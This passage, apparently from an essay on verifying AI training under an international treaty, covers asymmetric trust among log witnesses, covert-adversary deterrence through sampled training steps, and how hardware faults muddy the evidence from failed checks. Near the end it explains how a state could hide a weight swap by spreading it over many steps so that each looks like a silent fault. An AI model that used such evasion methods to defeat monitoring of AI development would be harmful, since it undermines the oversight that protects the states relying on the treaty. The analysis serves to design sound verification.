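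An adversary structure is still one list that everyone shares. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) lets each participant write its own list of groups that may fail. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) calls a participant "wise" if its list covers the failures that actually happen. The lists have to be compatible with one another, so participants cannot choose them freely.

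The log witnesses are an example of what "compatible" means. Suppose P and V each appoint two witnesses, and there are also four neutral ones. V thinks that P's two witnesses and at most one neutral may cheat, and P thinks the same of V's two and at most one neutral. Each state can then require countersignatures from its own two witnesses and any three neutrals. Any two sets of three neutrals share at least two members, so at least one shared witness is honest and will refuse to sign conflicting logs. With only three neutrals, each state could require just two of them, because requiring all three would give a dishonest one a veto. The two sets might then share only one witness, who could be dishonest and sign conflicting logs.

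In general, let $F_P$ be a group on P's list, $F_V$ one on V's list, and $F_{PV}$ a group that both think may fail. The lists are compatible if

$$F_P \cup F_V \cup F_{PV} \neq \text{all witnesses}$$

for every choice of the three groups, and if the same holds for every other pair of participants. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) states that suitable sets of countersigners exist exactly when this condition holds. With eight witnesses, an ordinary protocol of this kind, which must tolerate cheating by *any* group up to a fixed size, can allow for only two cheats. Here each state can allow for three because it specifies which three.

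The guarantee may then protect some states and not others. If P's two witnesses and one neutral all cheat, V's assumptions cover that failure, but those of a third state that allowed for only two cheats do not. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) contrasts this with the usual model, in which a single shared list covers the actual failures. V's evidence may therefore be sound for V but worthless to an ally with different beliefs, which matters if V needs that ally to help punish P.

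### When a chance of being caught is enough

So far, V has wanted P's chance of escaping detection to be tiny. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced a weaker standard for opponents who will cheat in any way they can but do not want to be caught. The protocol must detect cheating with some reasonable probability, but it need not make successful cheating almost impossible.

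Cankaya applies this to treaties. Let $q$ be the chance that V catches P, $L$ what P loses if caught, and $G$ what P expects to gain. Cheating is not worthwhile if

$$qL > G.$$

If the penalty is more than four times the gain from cheating, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. When P falsifies 1 percent of its steps, V needs 29 samples to reach a 25 percent chance of detection and 1,000 to reach 99.996 percent.

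Cryptographers adopted the weaker standard because it requires much less work. Goyal, Mohassel and Smith, in *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*, explain that it let Aumann and Lindell replace computationally heavy zero-knowledge proofs with cut-and-choose, in which one side prepares several copies of an object and the other opens a random selection to check that they were made correctly. Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, describe a method that catches cheating with probability 1/4 and takes about twice the work of a protocol that assumes everyone follows the rules. It requires an honest majority, which P and V do not have by themselves.

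The argument justifies fewer samples only if V can impose a penalty that P fears. If P believes that a more powerful model would give it a decisive military advantage, its gain from cheating, $G$, may be larger than any penalty V could threaten. A single swap of weights from a hidden cluster is also hard to deter. V has a 0.1 percent chance of sampling that step, so the penalty $L$ would have to exceed 1,000 times $G$.

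Each attempt must also expose P to detection. Private attempts to forge a proof do not, so V can relax the sampling error but not the proofs' cryptographic strength. Cankaya acknowledges a similar problem with physical attacks, which P can practise on a replica of the equipment. He replies that P would still have to defeat every layer of protection at once to use the attack on the real system.

Deterrence is less useful to P, because catching V after it has stolen P's weights does not get them back. Cankaya accepts some undetected cheating if it is too small to matter, but accepts practically no leaks to the verifier.

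### What a failed check proves

The penalty deters P only if V can show that cheating caused a failed check. If other states accept V's explanation with probability $a$, the condition becomes $qaL > G$. Convincing them will be difficult, because even an honest frontier run may contain 100 to 1,000 silent data corruptions, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate.

Suppose V initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that P falsified 1 percent of its steps. V samples 1,000 of a million steps and finds at least one mismatch. Such a cheat would almost certainly produce one, but so would an honest run with 100 faults about 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that P cheated rises to

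$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.095} \approx 36\%.$$

If an honest run has 1,000 faults, the figure is only 8 percent. An automatic penalty large enough to deter cheating would therefore put an honest P at serious risk, and P might refuse to sign.

Baker and colleagues are less worried and call hardware errors very rare. The two studies they cite found at most 1 and 30 errors per billion device-hours. At those rates, a run of ten million chip-hours would average fewer than one error. But those studies counted temporary memory errors, while the higher estimate covers silent corruption more broadly, including processors that calculate wrongly. The higher estimate uses sources from 2021, so V would need measurements from P's type of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a computation when results differ. For a logged training step, this would confirm that the log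 is wrong but not why.

Their plan for ambiguous findings can help more. V would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in some arms-control treaties. It could then examine the suspicious part of the run more closely. If V checked another 3,000 steps, an honest run would produce about 0.3 to 3 mismatches on average, while a run with 1 percent of its steps falsified would produce at least 30. Beyond that, V could ask to see more of P's data, demand that P switch off its clusters during the investigation, or impose part of the penalty. Partial penalties would stop P from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one.

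Each request for more data puts more of P's secrets at risk, and V could deliberately cause faults to justify such requests, so P and V need to agree on the steps in advance. Cankaya also counts missing or mismatched data as an outright failure by P. But if the data matches its hash and only the rerun gives a different result, he would have the states investigate.

More samples won't explain a single false step, such as a swap of weights. The clusters in the isolated room could instead measure how far the logged weights are from the recomputed ones. One training step normally moves each weight only slightly, so a large change across the whole model would be hard to blame on a flipped bit. But P could spread the change over hundreds of steps and make each part look like a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say researchers must measure how faults are distributed on current chips before anyone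 can design a statistical test to detect this kind of disguise.
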